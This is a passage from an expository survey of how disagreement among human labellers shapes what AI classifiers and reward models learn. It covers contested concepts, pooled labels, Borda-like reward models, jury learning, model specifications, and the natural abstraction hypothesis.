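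There is stronger evidence that networks miss the spread because of their training data. Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on official labels and trained them further on the CIFAR-10H images, changing only the labels. For one network, DenseNet, the cross-entropy with people's answers (lower is better) was 0.59 after further training on official labels and 0.32 after training on the share of people who chose each label. Training on single labels drawn at random from people's answers did just as well, at 0.31. The same was true of four other networks. The networks could therefore learn the spread from individual answers, without being trained on the shares, as long as those answers had not been replaced with one official label.

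Not all of that improvement came from information about people. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their official labels, lowered DenseNet's cross-entropy to 0.36 without any human judgments, perhaps because it makes networks less confident in general. But mixup barely helped another network, PyramidNet, whose cross-entropy was 0.51 with official labels, 0.49 with mixup, and 0.28 with people's label shares.

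Majority labels also cause problems in testing. If a label is decided by a single vote, replacing one labeller can reverse it, which can in turn reverse the ranking of two closely matched AI systems. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, instead estimate how strict and reliable each labeller is and give partial credit when the right label is uncertain. Their method assumes that each item has a correct level of quality, so it is better suited to mistakes and differences in strictness than to lasting differences of opinion.

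The training goal probably matters too. When Ni and colleagues asked for the most likely label instead of the split, the models trained for verifiable answers beat the conventional ones in 62.5% of comparisons. They could identify the popular answer but were worse at estimating how many people would reject it. Ni and colleagues also read the reasoning in 40 cases where the two kinds of model gave different answers. In 85% of these cases, the reasoning of the model trained for verifiable answers focused on the labelling instructions, as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the conventional model's reasoning covered how people from different backgrounds might react.

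Four of the five models trained for verifiable answers were smaller ones that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, so their weakness might come from the examples they imitated as much as from the reward. A cleaner test of the training goal would train two copies of one model on the same items that people disagree on, rewarding one copy for naming the majority label and the other for predicting the share of people who chose it.

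## Concepts whose meaning is disputed

A model can correctly predict that 60% of people will call a comment offensive without settling whether it is offensive. The other 40% may have read the comment just as carefully but apply a different standard for what counts as offensive.

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) compares two arguments about a picture. People who argue about whether it is an oil painting usually agree on what "oil painting" means, so an expert could settle the matter. But if they argue about whether it is a work of art, they may disagree about how to use that term. Gallie calls a concept essentially contested if using it properly inevitably involves endless disputes about its proper use.

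He illustrates this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. The game has no points or judges, and the champions are whoever plays it best. One team relies on speed, another on direction and a third on spin, and each team's supporters call their own side the champions. "Champions" then meets five conditions:

1. The word praises an achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
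3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and has some understanding of their criteria.

Gallie thinks "democracy" roughly fits his definition of an essentially contested concept. Some people stress the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, others the equal chance of every citizen to reach office, and others continuous participation in politics. People understand "social justice" in two main ways, as rewarding merit or as giving everyone who cooperates the means for a decent life.

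Gallie's fourth condition is the most worrying for a learner. He says that a person's proper use of a disputed word is no sure guide to how they will properly use it in a new situation. A model could then match all of someone's past judgments about what is democratic and still get their next one wrong.

### Are the two sides talking past each other?

Gallie accepts that his five conditions can't rule out the possibility that the supporters only seem to disagree. One group might mean "the best fast bowlers" and the other "the best straight bowlers", in which case both could be right. He therefore adds two more conditions. The rival uses must all derive from an exemplar whose authority everyone accepts, such as an earlier team that all the current teams are trying to imitate. It must also be plausible that competition between the rival uses helps to sustain or develop what was good about the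 exemplar.

For democracy, the exemplar is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. People who revere the French Revolution but emphasize different parts of it are arguing about the same thing. *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* (Evnine, 2014) defends Gallie's theory on the basis of this requirement for a shared exemplar, which Evnine thinks other interpreters have neglected. Gallie admits that "art" has no single exemplar and that competition over "democracy" might just inflame conflicts.

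Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, answer the objection differently. They grant that the two sides may mean different things, but argue that the disagreement can still be real. Suppose two cooks taste the same chili and agree about how it tastes, but only one calls it spicy. They are negotiating how hot food has to be before they call it "spicy", which matters because it affects whether they add more chili. Plunkett and Sundell call such a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation.

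In their more serious example, two speakers disagree about whether waterboarding is torture. One follows the United Nations and defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. The other follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or lasting damage to an important bodily function. Each may be right by their own definition, but they still disagree about which definition should guide law and morality, and the answer matters a great deal.

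In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques objects that a negotiation over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. She argues that a full account of such disputes needs stronger commitments about what values are.

A model can learn both definitions of torture without resolving this debate if the data record which one each labeller used, as with the two comparison groups for "tall". More data wouldn't remove the disagreement, because neither label is a mistake. The labels also can't be used to decide which definition a court should use.

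### How many concepts share one word

People may also use different concepts without realizing it. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave each of 1,799 people one word, either an animal such as "finch" or the name of a US politician. Each person answered 36 questions about it, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch, then answered them all again. Their two answers matched in 88% of cases.

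Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort people into groups with similar answers. The model is biased toward fewer groups and allows for people answering inconsistently, so it adds a group only when the differences are too regular to be mistakes. With up to about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two random people had a 14% to 70% chance of belonging to the same group for an animal, and a 13% to 33% chance for a politician. A second experiment, which asked 1,000 people whether adjectives such as "smart" applied to the same animals and politicians, found similar numbers of groups.

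The participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. They typically said about two-thirds, whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80%. Their estimates rose only when the true share was above 80%. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared tended to think they were in the majority. Someone writing a codebook could easily leave a word undefined because they likewise assume that most people share their understanding of it.

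There are two reasons to be cautious about this study. First, Marti and colleagues report average agreement between people of 50%, and as little as 33% for some words. These can't be simple rates of agreement, because two randomly chosen people will give the same answer to a question with two options about half the time or more, however opinion is divided. The groups are therefore better evidence than the agreement figures. Second, the study shows differences in what people associate with a word more directly than differences in how they would label examples. People who disagree about whether finches are more like whales or penguins may still agree about which birds are finches.

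### What a model learns from pooled labels

Engineers usually combine everyone's labels without recording who used which standard. If there are two groups, the larger group's label is always the most common, so a model that learns to predict the most common label learns that group's standard. With three or more groups, the model can learn a standard that nobody holds.

Suppose a third of labellers call a country democratic if it has competitive elections, a third if everyone has an equal chance of reaching office, and a third if citizens participate continuously in politics. The majority will then call a country democratic whenever it has at least two of these features. This rule is easy to learn, but none of the labellers uses it. A model trained on the majority labels will classify a country without competitive elections as democratic if it has the other two features, and a country with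 competitive elections as undemocratic if it has neither of the other two.

If each feature is present in half the countries, independently of the others, two randomly chosen labellers agree 67% of the time, for a kappa of 0.33. The model agrees with a randomly chosen labeller 75% of the time, which is more often than the labellers agree with each other, but it gets a quarter of the countries wrong by each group's labels.

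### A majority winner that loses

Rankings can produce a stranger result. Suppose 100 people rank three chatbot answers. Fifty-five rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 45 rank B first, C second and A third. A would win a majority vote against either B or C by 55 to 45.

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives points for each place in a ranking. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none:

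| Answer | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method of training reward models ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, if the data are unlimited and every pair of answers is compared equally often. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log-odds that one is preferred to the other, and training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. An answer that wins more comparisons in total therefore gets a higher score, even if it loses head to head against a lower-scoring answer.

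In this example, the best-fitting scores imply that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do. B scores higher because everyone prefers it to C. If the engineers had left C out, A would have come first, so the model's ranking of two answers can depend on a third that nobody likes best.

B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. But the Borda count rewards dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 55 people who prefer A pretended to like C more than B, A would win with 110 points, against 100 for C and 90 for B.

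### Hidden context

The reward model's input doesn't show that two groups produced these rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the model's input, including who is choosing, what standard they have in mind and any passing influence on their judgment.

They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Low-income students benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a form of US government aid, while high-income students would slightly prefer to hear about something else. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth ten points to a low-income student and minus one point to a high-income student. If 80% of users have high incomes, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but 80% of users would choose a response that doesn't mention the grant. A reward model trained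 on these choices would teach the chatbot to leave it out.

More comparisons don't help, because a choice shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such choices can always rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited data.

They also tested real data that mix two standards. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, half the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and half which was less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, without indicating which standard applied. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

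| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the answer people found more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness model judged helpfulness no better than chance. The combined model partly learned both standards, but it prioritized helpfulness over harmlessness in a quarter of the jailbreaks.

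As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range should be wide when two standards conflict. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined, so the method detected the mixture without anyone labelling it. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range made the models more cautious. In the best case, they scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of jailbreaks, and their accuracy on helpfulness was still 66.2%.

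### Preferences that diverge

The Anthropic dataset mixed two standards on purpose, but in other preference data people apply their own. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of AI answers. They counted preferences as diverging if people chose different answers and at least one person had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

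Three of the researchers read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The most common cause was the length and detail of the answers, which affected 38% of the pairs in one dataset and 44% in the other. About a fifth of the pairs in each dataset involved a request that people could reasonably read in two ways. For example, when a user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one answer described what such a server does and the other began to act like one.

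Some disagreements concerned the standards that safety training is meant to teach. In one dataset, 16% of the response pairs that people disagreed about involved a dispute over safety, such as whether to list acceptable ways of physically disciplining a pet. In another 20%, both responses were refusals, and people disagreed about which was the better refusal.

Reward models largely missed these divisions. One model, trained on average scores from the second dataset, predicted how helpful people would find each answer on a five-point scale. The table shows the average gap between its scores for the two answers in a pair:

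| People's judgments | Gap between the model's scores |
|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 1.57 |
| Strongly preferred different answers | 1.34 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |

The reward model was almost as decisive about the response pairs that people disagreed on most as about those they agreed on. A chatbot trained with it would get nearly as large a reward for pleasing one side of a dispute as for pleasing everyone. Training on every individual judgment made the models less decisive overall, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that the models still failed to distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones.

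Even a perfect single score for each answer can't distinguish indifference from disagreement. Two answers can score equally because nobody cares which they get, or because half of people strongly prefer the first and the other half strongly prefer the second. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer, much as Siththaranjan and colleagues did. These models identified divisive pairs better than standard reward models did, with a ROC AUC 0.16 higher.

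### Choosing a jury

A company with a model of every labeller still has to decide whose judgment counts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes that decision explicit. Its system learns to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a new comment. An operator then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women with a certain mix of political views. The system repeatedly draws jurors who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

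Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments. The share of non-white people on their juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as large. Using these juries instead of the dataset's own mix of people changed 14% of the decisions. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. Although it modelled each person's standards separately, it also predicted the average rating of all labellers more accurately, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41.

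Jury learning shows an operator the results of each choice of jury, but it cannot determine which jury is right. Gordon and colleagues argue that it is progress when the operator is well-intentioned. A less scrupulous operator could use it to find a jury that gives the answers they want.

### Written rules and their readers

AI companies also try to settle disputes about standards by writing the standards down in a model specification, a document that describes how a company's models should behave. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when a specification's principles conflict or don't cover a case, labellers and training programs have to determine what the model should do.

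In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in OpenAI's specification. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Three models from different companies then read the whole specification and judged whether five OpenAI models' answers complied with it.

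Any two of these judges gave the same verdict only about 70% of the time, and kappa for all three was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. Among the requests where the OpenAI models' answers differed most, all five models broke the specification on 9.7% if at least two judges had to object to an answer, and on 49.4% if one objection was enough. Among requests where the models' answers were similar, the figure was only 0.7% when two judges had to object.

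Zhang, Sleight and colleagues conclude that disagreement among models helps locate faults in the specification. When five models try very different answers and none complies with the specification, its principles may conflict. They also found requests where very different answers all complied, which suggests that the specification gave too little guidance on which was best. The requests were deliberately difficult, though, so the results don't show how often these problems arise in ordinary use.

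Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, cite a similar result for written principles derived from people's preferences. Different readers who applied the same set of principles agreed only 73% of the time. Dong and colleagues propose measuring a rule's ambiguity by asking many people whether it permits or prohibits particular cases. If x is one person's judgment, from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (permitted), and x̄ is the average, the score for a case is

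4x̄(1 − x̄) = average of 4x(1 − x) + 4 × variance of x between people

The score is 1 if everyone is undecided at 0.5, and also if half are sure the rule permits the case and half are sure it doesn't. The whole score comes from the first term, which measures indecision within each person, when everyone is undecided, and from the second term, which measures differences between people, when they are split. A borderline case should mostly raise the first term, and a dispute about what the rule means should mostly raise the second.

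Dong and colleagues studied two large public discussions and found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. This is evidence against the argument, sometimes made for vague rules, that they help opponents reach a compromise. The analysis used language models in place of human readers, so the result depends on how well the models imitate people.

### One reading presented as the answer

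A language model that has read many definitions of a disputed word may still give a user just one. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call it ambiguity collapse when a model settles on one of several legitimate readings of a term, bypassing the usual human debate. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and asked ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing every book.

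People and institutions also have to pick one reading, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often must do so to be useful. But they see three differences. One model can apply its reading to a huge number of questions, users may take its confident answer as final, and there is usually no identifiable author to hold responsible and no way to appeal. By contrast, a court that defines "torture" gives reasons, and other courts can overrule it.

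Their paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often collapse occurs or how much harm it does. But if Gallie is right that competition between rival uses can develop a concept, a widely used model that always picks the same reading could slow that development. Different models may pick different readings, as the three judges of OpenAI's specification did, but someone who consults only one won't see the others' readings.

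### Which failure to expect

A model trained on a contested concept can fail in three ways. It can learn no standard at all. It can learn one standard and apply it to everyone, whether that standard belongs to a real group or is a mixture like the two-out-of-three rule for democracy. Or it can learn every group's standard and have no rule for choosing between them. In the democracy example, these models would score as follows:

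| What the model learned | Score against each of the three groups | Score against a random labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it guesses) | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% |
| The elections standard | 100%, 50%, 50% | 67% |
| At least two of the three features | 75%, 75%, 75% | 75% |
| All three standards, and it knows the labeller's group | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% |

The scores for each group show that the second model has learned one standard perfectly. An ordinary test reports only the last column, where a score of 67% could easily look like poor learning.

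Disagreement about a concept's meaning is weak evidence that a model will learn nothing. A model needs consistent standards to learn from, and groups that disagree completely can each apply their own standard consistently. Participants in Marti and colleagues' study mostly gave the same answers when asked again, although this was within one session and they may have remembered some of them. Gordon and colleagues' model predicted individual jurors' answers much better than a model that gave one answer for everyone. People contradicting themselves would be a better warning sign, as would standards that change unpredictably, which Gallie's fourth condition suggests may happen.

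When engineers pool the labels, disagreement about a concept's meaning is much stronger evidence that the model will apply one standard to everyone than that it will fail to learn the concept. The model has to give a single answer to people who want different ones, and that answer depends on who did the labelling and which examples they compared. The reward models that strongly preferred one response in pairs that divided annotators fit this pattern.

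Recording who gave each label can prevent that, but it leads to the third failure. Many language models may already have this problem, since their training data contain arguments from every side. One way to check is to ask a model whether waterboarding is torture under the United Nations definition and then under the Justice Department's. If it applies both correctly but always uses the same one when the user doesn't specify, it has learned both standards but lacks a good rule for choosing between them.

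More labels of the same kind won't supply that rule. In the example with three chatbot answers, A wins by majority vote and B wins by Borda count, from the same 100 rankings. The company could ask the 100 people which method they prefer, but it would then need a method for counting those votes.

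## Natural abstractions and what shared words show

People argue about what counts as democratic, but strangers who have never discussed the word "tree" will usually point to the same plants. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers an explanation. It holds that many different learners will come to use the same patterns in the world because those patterns make prediction easier. If that is true of a concept, a model can learn most of it from the world, and labels only have to show which of the model's existing concepts people mean.

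### Information that matters at a distance

Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* starts from the fact that most details of an object have no traceable effect far away. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree slightly affect the air around it, but the air's random motion hides that effect before it reaches an observer. An abstraction keeps only the information that can still be detected far away. It is natural if roughly the same summary works whatever counts as "far away". Such summaries are useful to a learner with limited memory, since it can't keep track of every molecule.

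Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn a version of this idea into a theorem. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X1 and X2. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden quantity, or latent variable, and the two may choose different ones. Alice's is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the latent, X1 contains no further information about X2.
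- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the latent.

Suppose X1 and X2 are photographs of the same tree, which is equally likely to be an oak or a pine. Each photograph shows the species, but the light and angle in one are unrelated to those in the other. The species is then a natural latent, because either photograph reveals it and nothing else connects the two. Bob might use a different latent, such as the species combined with the light in the first photograph, but it has to determine the species. Otherwise, the first photograph would help him predict the second even if he knew the latent's value, so the latent would not explain the whole connection.

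Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. If one of the photographs did not determine Alice's latent, Bob could use that photograph as his own latent, and he could not work out hers from it.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately. If each photograph is blurred enough to suggest the wrong species 10% of the time, one photograph reduces the uncertainty about the species from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. But if X1 and X2 are two sets of eleven such photographs with independent errors, each set reduces it to less than 0.004 bits.

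In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails was more common in the first, and most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. So a summary can be very nearly natural and still have borderline cases.

The theorem's guarantee covers only learners who make the same predictions and whose latents fully explain the connection, and some parts of the world have no natural latent. The theorem also doesn't determine which word goes with which latent. Wentworth and Lorell say learners still have to do the hard work of matching them. Two labellers could therefore have all the same latents and disagree only about which one "tree" names.

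### From a shared word to a shared pattern

Wentworth's argument from language to the world has four steps:

1. People learn many words from a few examples.
2. They then apply those words to the same things.
3. So the words name real patterns.
4. So other capable learners will find those patterns too.

The first step implies that people have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. There are about a million ways to sort 20 objects into two groups, and three yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most eight of them. A child who learns a word from three labels must already have ruled out nearly all the other groupings. Hu (2025) adds in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* that this depends on shared experience. A one-line dictionary entry is enough to translate "horse" into Chinese, but people who had never seen a horse would need a long description.

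Wentworth suggests testing the second step by putting two people in separate, identical rooms and asking each to point to whatever the word names. If they keep pointing to the same thing, he takes this as clear evidence that the pattern exists.

The third step is less secure, because people share brains and senses as well as a world, and two people with the same built-in bias would also point to the same thing. Prediction can help distinguish a shared bias from a real pattern. If someone can examine a few trees and learn facts that hold for other trees, the pattern is not just a habit of human minds. The fourth step holds only if the other learner has similar data and some use for the pattern.

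If agreement is evidence for a pattern, disagreement is some evidence against it, but how much depends on which items people disagree about. Suppose people disagree about some carefully chosen case for 95% of words that name a real pattern and 99% of words that don't. Finding such a case is then almost no evidence against a pattern. But suppose people disagree about ordinary, randomly chosen items for 10% of words that name a real pattern and 60% of words that don't. That disagreement multiplies the odds against a pattern by six. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two situations is realistic, since a philosopher can find a hard case for almost any word.

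### Is an acorn a tree?

Wentworth defended this argument in an online exchange with another alignment researcher, Charlie Steiner. Steiner had been thinking about how an AI could learn human values, and it had seemed obvious to him that the phrase "human values" referred to something. He came to think this was a mistake, because people can make up a label without first finding a thing for it to name, so the existence of a word doesn't show that anything in the world corresponds to it.

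Wentworth replied that people who had lived among trees but apart from the rest of humanity would still have a word for trees. Someone can have a word for a pattern that doesn't exist, and another person can pick up the word, but the two would then fail the test with the two rooms. He granted that "human values" is too abstract for that exact test, but thought there was enough similar evidence.

Steiner then asked about harder cases. He asked whether an acorn or a seedling is a tree, and whether it matters if the acorn sprouted in a plastic bag or in the ground. He also asked about a dead tree that has fallen over, a log, and a log without its bark. Some culture would probably disagree with Wentworth about at least two of these, and Wentworth might disagree with himself in a different context. Steiner accepted that trees exist and that a good program would find a cluster roughly matching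 the word, but he thought an AI looking for the one true definition would quickly run into trouble.

Wentworth called these the wrong questions, because a cluster can have a precise definition without having sharp edges. His example was a cluster of data points that follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.55 and a variance of 2.08. Some points at the edge may be hard to classify, but the two numbers are still exact. In the same way, "tree" refers to a precise model of what trees are like, even if that model doesn't determine whether a log is a tree.

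Adding a second cluster shows how both can be true. Suppose it has the same size and shape, with a mean of 8. For about 7% of the points, even a learner that knew both means and variances exactly would have odds no better than 70–30 on which cluster they came from. More data would locate the clusters more precisely but would not reduce that 7%. Labellers who knew everything about the two clusters could still disagree about those points.

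Suppose someone calls logs trees in one conversation but not in another. Steiner objected that Wentworth was assuming this person has a single concept in which logs are partly trees, when they might equally have two related concepts and use the same word for both. Steiner also doubted that there was a unique way to match a word to a pattern, because the result depends on the learner's starting assumptions and on the level of abstraction it assigns to human concepts. With limited data, these choices can lead to different groupings.

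Wentworth answered that the single concept follows from using the word to make predictions. If people can learn facts about trees by examining logs, then logs share the pattern. A learner with one concept for saplings and living trees and another for logs would miss those facts and predict less well. He agreed that not every program would find the right pattern with a realistic amount of data, but he expected a wide range of learners to converge as they saw more of the same world.

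Each of them seems partly right about the log. A log is a good guide to a living tree's wood and growth rings but a poor guide to its leaves or its need for water. Grouping logs with trees therefore helps with some predictions, and leaving them out helps with others. Both groupings are real patterns, so a labeller who rejects logs need not be mistaken, but a learner can't tell from the word alone which grouping to use.

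Wentworth also limited his reply to a single person, setting aside disagreement between people as "orthogonal" to his point. His answer works well for borderline cases, where everyone may have the same cluster in mind, but it doesn't show that two people who argue about "fair" share a cluster.

### The things people value and the values themselves

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth compares human values to the branching patterns of trees. He argues that "human" is a natural abstraction, just as "tree" is, and that values are one of the properties that come with it. He gives a 70% chance that many kinds of system trained for prediction will develop a simple internal representation of human values.

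He later said the essay had blurred two claims. He endorses the claim that the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions, but he is agnostic about whether human values themselves are.

The distinction matters for labels such as "harmful", which can involve both facts and values. Whether a dose of a drug will injure someone is a factual question, while how much risk an adult may choose to take is a question of values. Labellers could agree about the injury but disagree about the acceptable risk, and a model could still learn which doses cause injury from their answers and everything else it had read. Disagreement about values may even be a sign that people share the underlying concepts, since they could hardly argue about how much freedom to give up for safety without a common concept of freedom.

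The stronger claim, that human values are natural, can also mean two things. It might mean that an alien civilization would arrive at similar values, or at least the idea of them, without ever meeting people. Or it might mean that anyone who studied people closely would need some representation of what they value. A sphere is natural in the first sense, while the shape of a human body is natural only in the second, because aliens would have no reason to think of it until they met humans. The claim is much easier to believe in the second sense, and that sense is enough for a model that has learned from human writing.

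But a model that represents human values need not act on them. Wentworth imagines engineers next training the model on human feedback, which is only a rough proxy for what people value. He hopes the feedback will be noisy. If the labels are good enough to point towards human values but too messy to show exactly how people produced them, the easiest way for the model to fit them may be to use the concept of human values it already has. With cleaner or more plentiful data, the model could fit the labels better by modelling the labellers, including their mistakes.

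On this view, some random disagreement could help. But Zhu and colleagues' bounds show that random noise matters less as labels accumulate, while mistakes that most labellers share remain. The range in which random disagreement helps would therefore shrink as the dataset grew, and Wentworth accepts that there may be no such range. He gives this step a 10–20% chance of working if the representation exists, and the whole path about 10%.

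### Different senses and different goals

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay replying to the hypothesis, argues that learners converge on the same concepts because they resemble each other, and hardly at all because of how the world is. A learner with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". Someone who has never encountered a laptop will not have a concept of one, and no amount of teaching would give a tarantula the concept of Bulgaria.

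The essay's most detailed example is a game on a grid of 36 pixels, each black or white. One program scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. With unlimited memory, it can store two rules for every pixel, or 72 rules, and needs no abstraction. If the program has to be short, it can work with four rules, but only by using the categories "top half" and "bottom half". A second program, which scores points for a black square in the middle and a white rim, will form the categories "middle" and "rim" instead, even though it receives the same kind of input from the same grid.

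A commenter on the essay agrees that learners need mostly the same environment to converge, but doesn't accept the other conditions. People can't see infrared or radio waves, yet they came to use both concepts as their science advanced. The commenter argues that each environment has its own set of natural abstractions. A narrow learner uses only some of them, while one capable enough to pursue many goals will need nearly all. The commenter adds that the hypothesis is testable, because it would be false if capable learners with different goals failed to converge.

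The pixel programs are about as narrow as a learner can be, so they don't refute this version. But they do suggest where to expect people to disagree about concepts. People have similar senses and brains and live in the same world, but they want different things. If goals shape concepts, people should disagree more over "offensive" than over "tree", and they do.

Another objection is that people use value concepts more to act than to predict. On this view, evolution gave people a jumble of rules of thumb that worked well enough in different situations, and such a jumble may make sense only to creatures that share it. In that case, people would find "human values" easy to grasp only because they are human. Wentworth replies by distinguishing people's values from their idea of their values. The jumble may not be natural, but he expects people's idea of it to be, because that idea is a summary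 that helps predict how other people will behave.

The best-known opponent is probably the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Wentworth's best guess, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis and expects AI systems to think in alien concepts, at least where it matters. Yudkowsky has conceded elsewhere that the purely predictive part of an AI's picture of the world may overlap noticeably with the human one. He worries mainly about concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind of whoever uses them, such as "easy to understand".

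Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree less on this point than they seem to. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth says that "easy for a human to understand" may well be a natural concept for predicting humans, but that he wouldn't expect an AI to use it internally the way a person does. Both could therefore accept that a model will know what people call harmful and still doubt that this knowledge will guide what it does.

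### Mistakes that people don't make

If networks form the same concepts as people, they should make similar mistakes. Researchers have collected unaltered photographs that image classifiers get wrong, and many of the errors look strange to people. One classifier mistook a dark, shiny stone for a sea lion.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that these classifiers learned one narrow task. They say the classifiers' simpler features, such as detectors for edges, curves and colours, are much like those people use. Only the high-level concepts are odd, on this view, because odd ones were good enough for the task. This could be true, but if so, a half-trained network should make mistakes like a small child's. If it doesn't, networks and people may be learning different concepts, rather than the same ones at different speeds.

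Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. They use some patterns, such as fine textures in images, that predict the right answer well but that people don't use. He also found only weak evidence that single units inside a network represent human concepts. He argues that a part of a network should count as representing "tree" only if it responds to trees and removing it damages the network's ability to deal with them. Many units that seem to represent a concept respond to it only loosely and fail the removal test.

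### Do different models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. The paper suggests that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

One way to test this is to give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each photograph, the researcher lists the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, does the same for its caption using the language model, and counts how many photograph-caption pairs appear on both lists. With 1,024 pairs, the lists would overlap by about 1% by chance.

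Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items at once, and these can rise with model size for uninteresting reasons. Larger models have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so larger models get more chances at a lucky match. Wider layers also raise some scores by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and measuring how high the scores were for mismatched pairs. Across 204 pairs of models, they then compared how closely each measure tracked the ability of the language model:

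| Measure | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Overall shape (Procrustes distance) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement or even on the distances between neighbours.

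Later studies dispute how far this similarity extends. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, linked all the items in each model with the shortest network of connections. More capable models shared more of these links, which suggests that they also agree about large-scale structure, though much less about distances. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this result mostly repeats the one about local structure.

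Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the correction. For one family of language models, the correction turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85, and they could predict the drop from properties of each model on its own. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the correction did not reverse the trend. It is therefore still unclear whether models are converging on the overall arrangement.

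*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested larger collections of items and found that the overlap between different models' nearest neighbours fell sharply, partly because the test gets harder as the collection grows. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the closest 1%, but ten out of 100,000 are the closest 0.01%. Shi and colleagues found that the overlap stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection. The rough neighbourhoods seem to be similar across models, while the fine detail within them matches much less, as one would expect of clusters with blurred edges.

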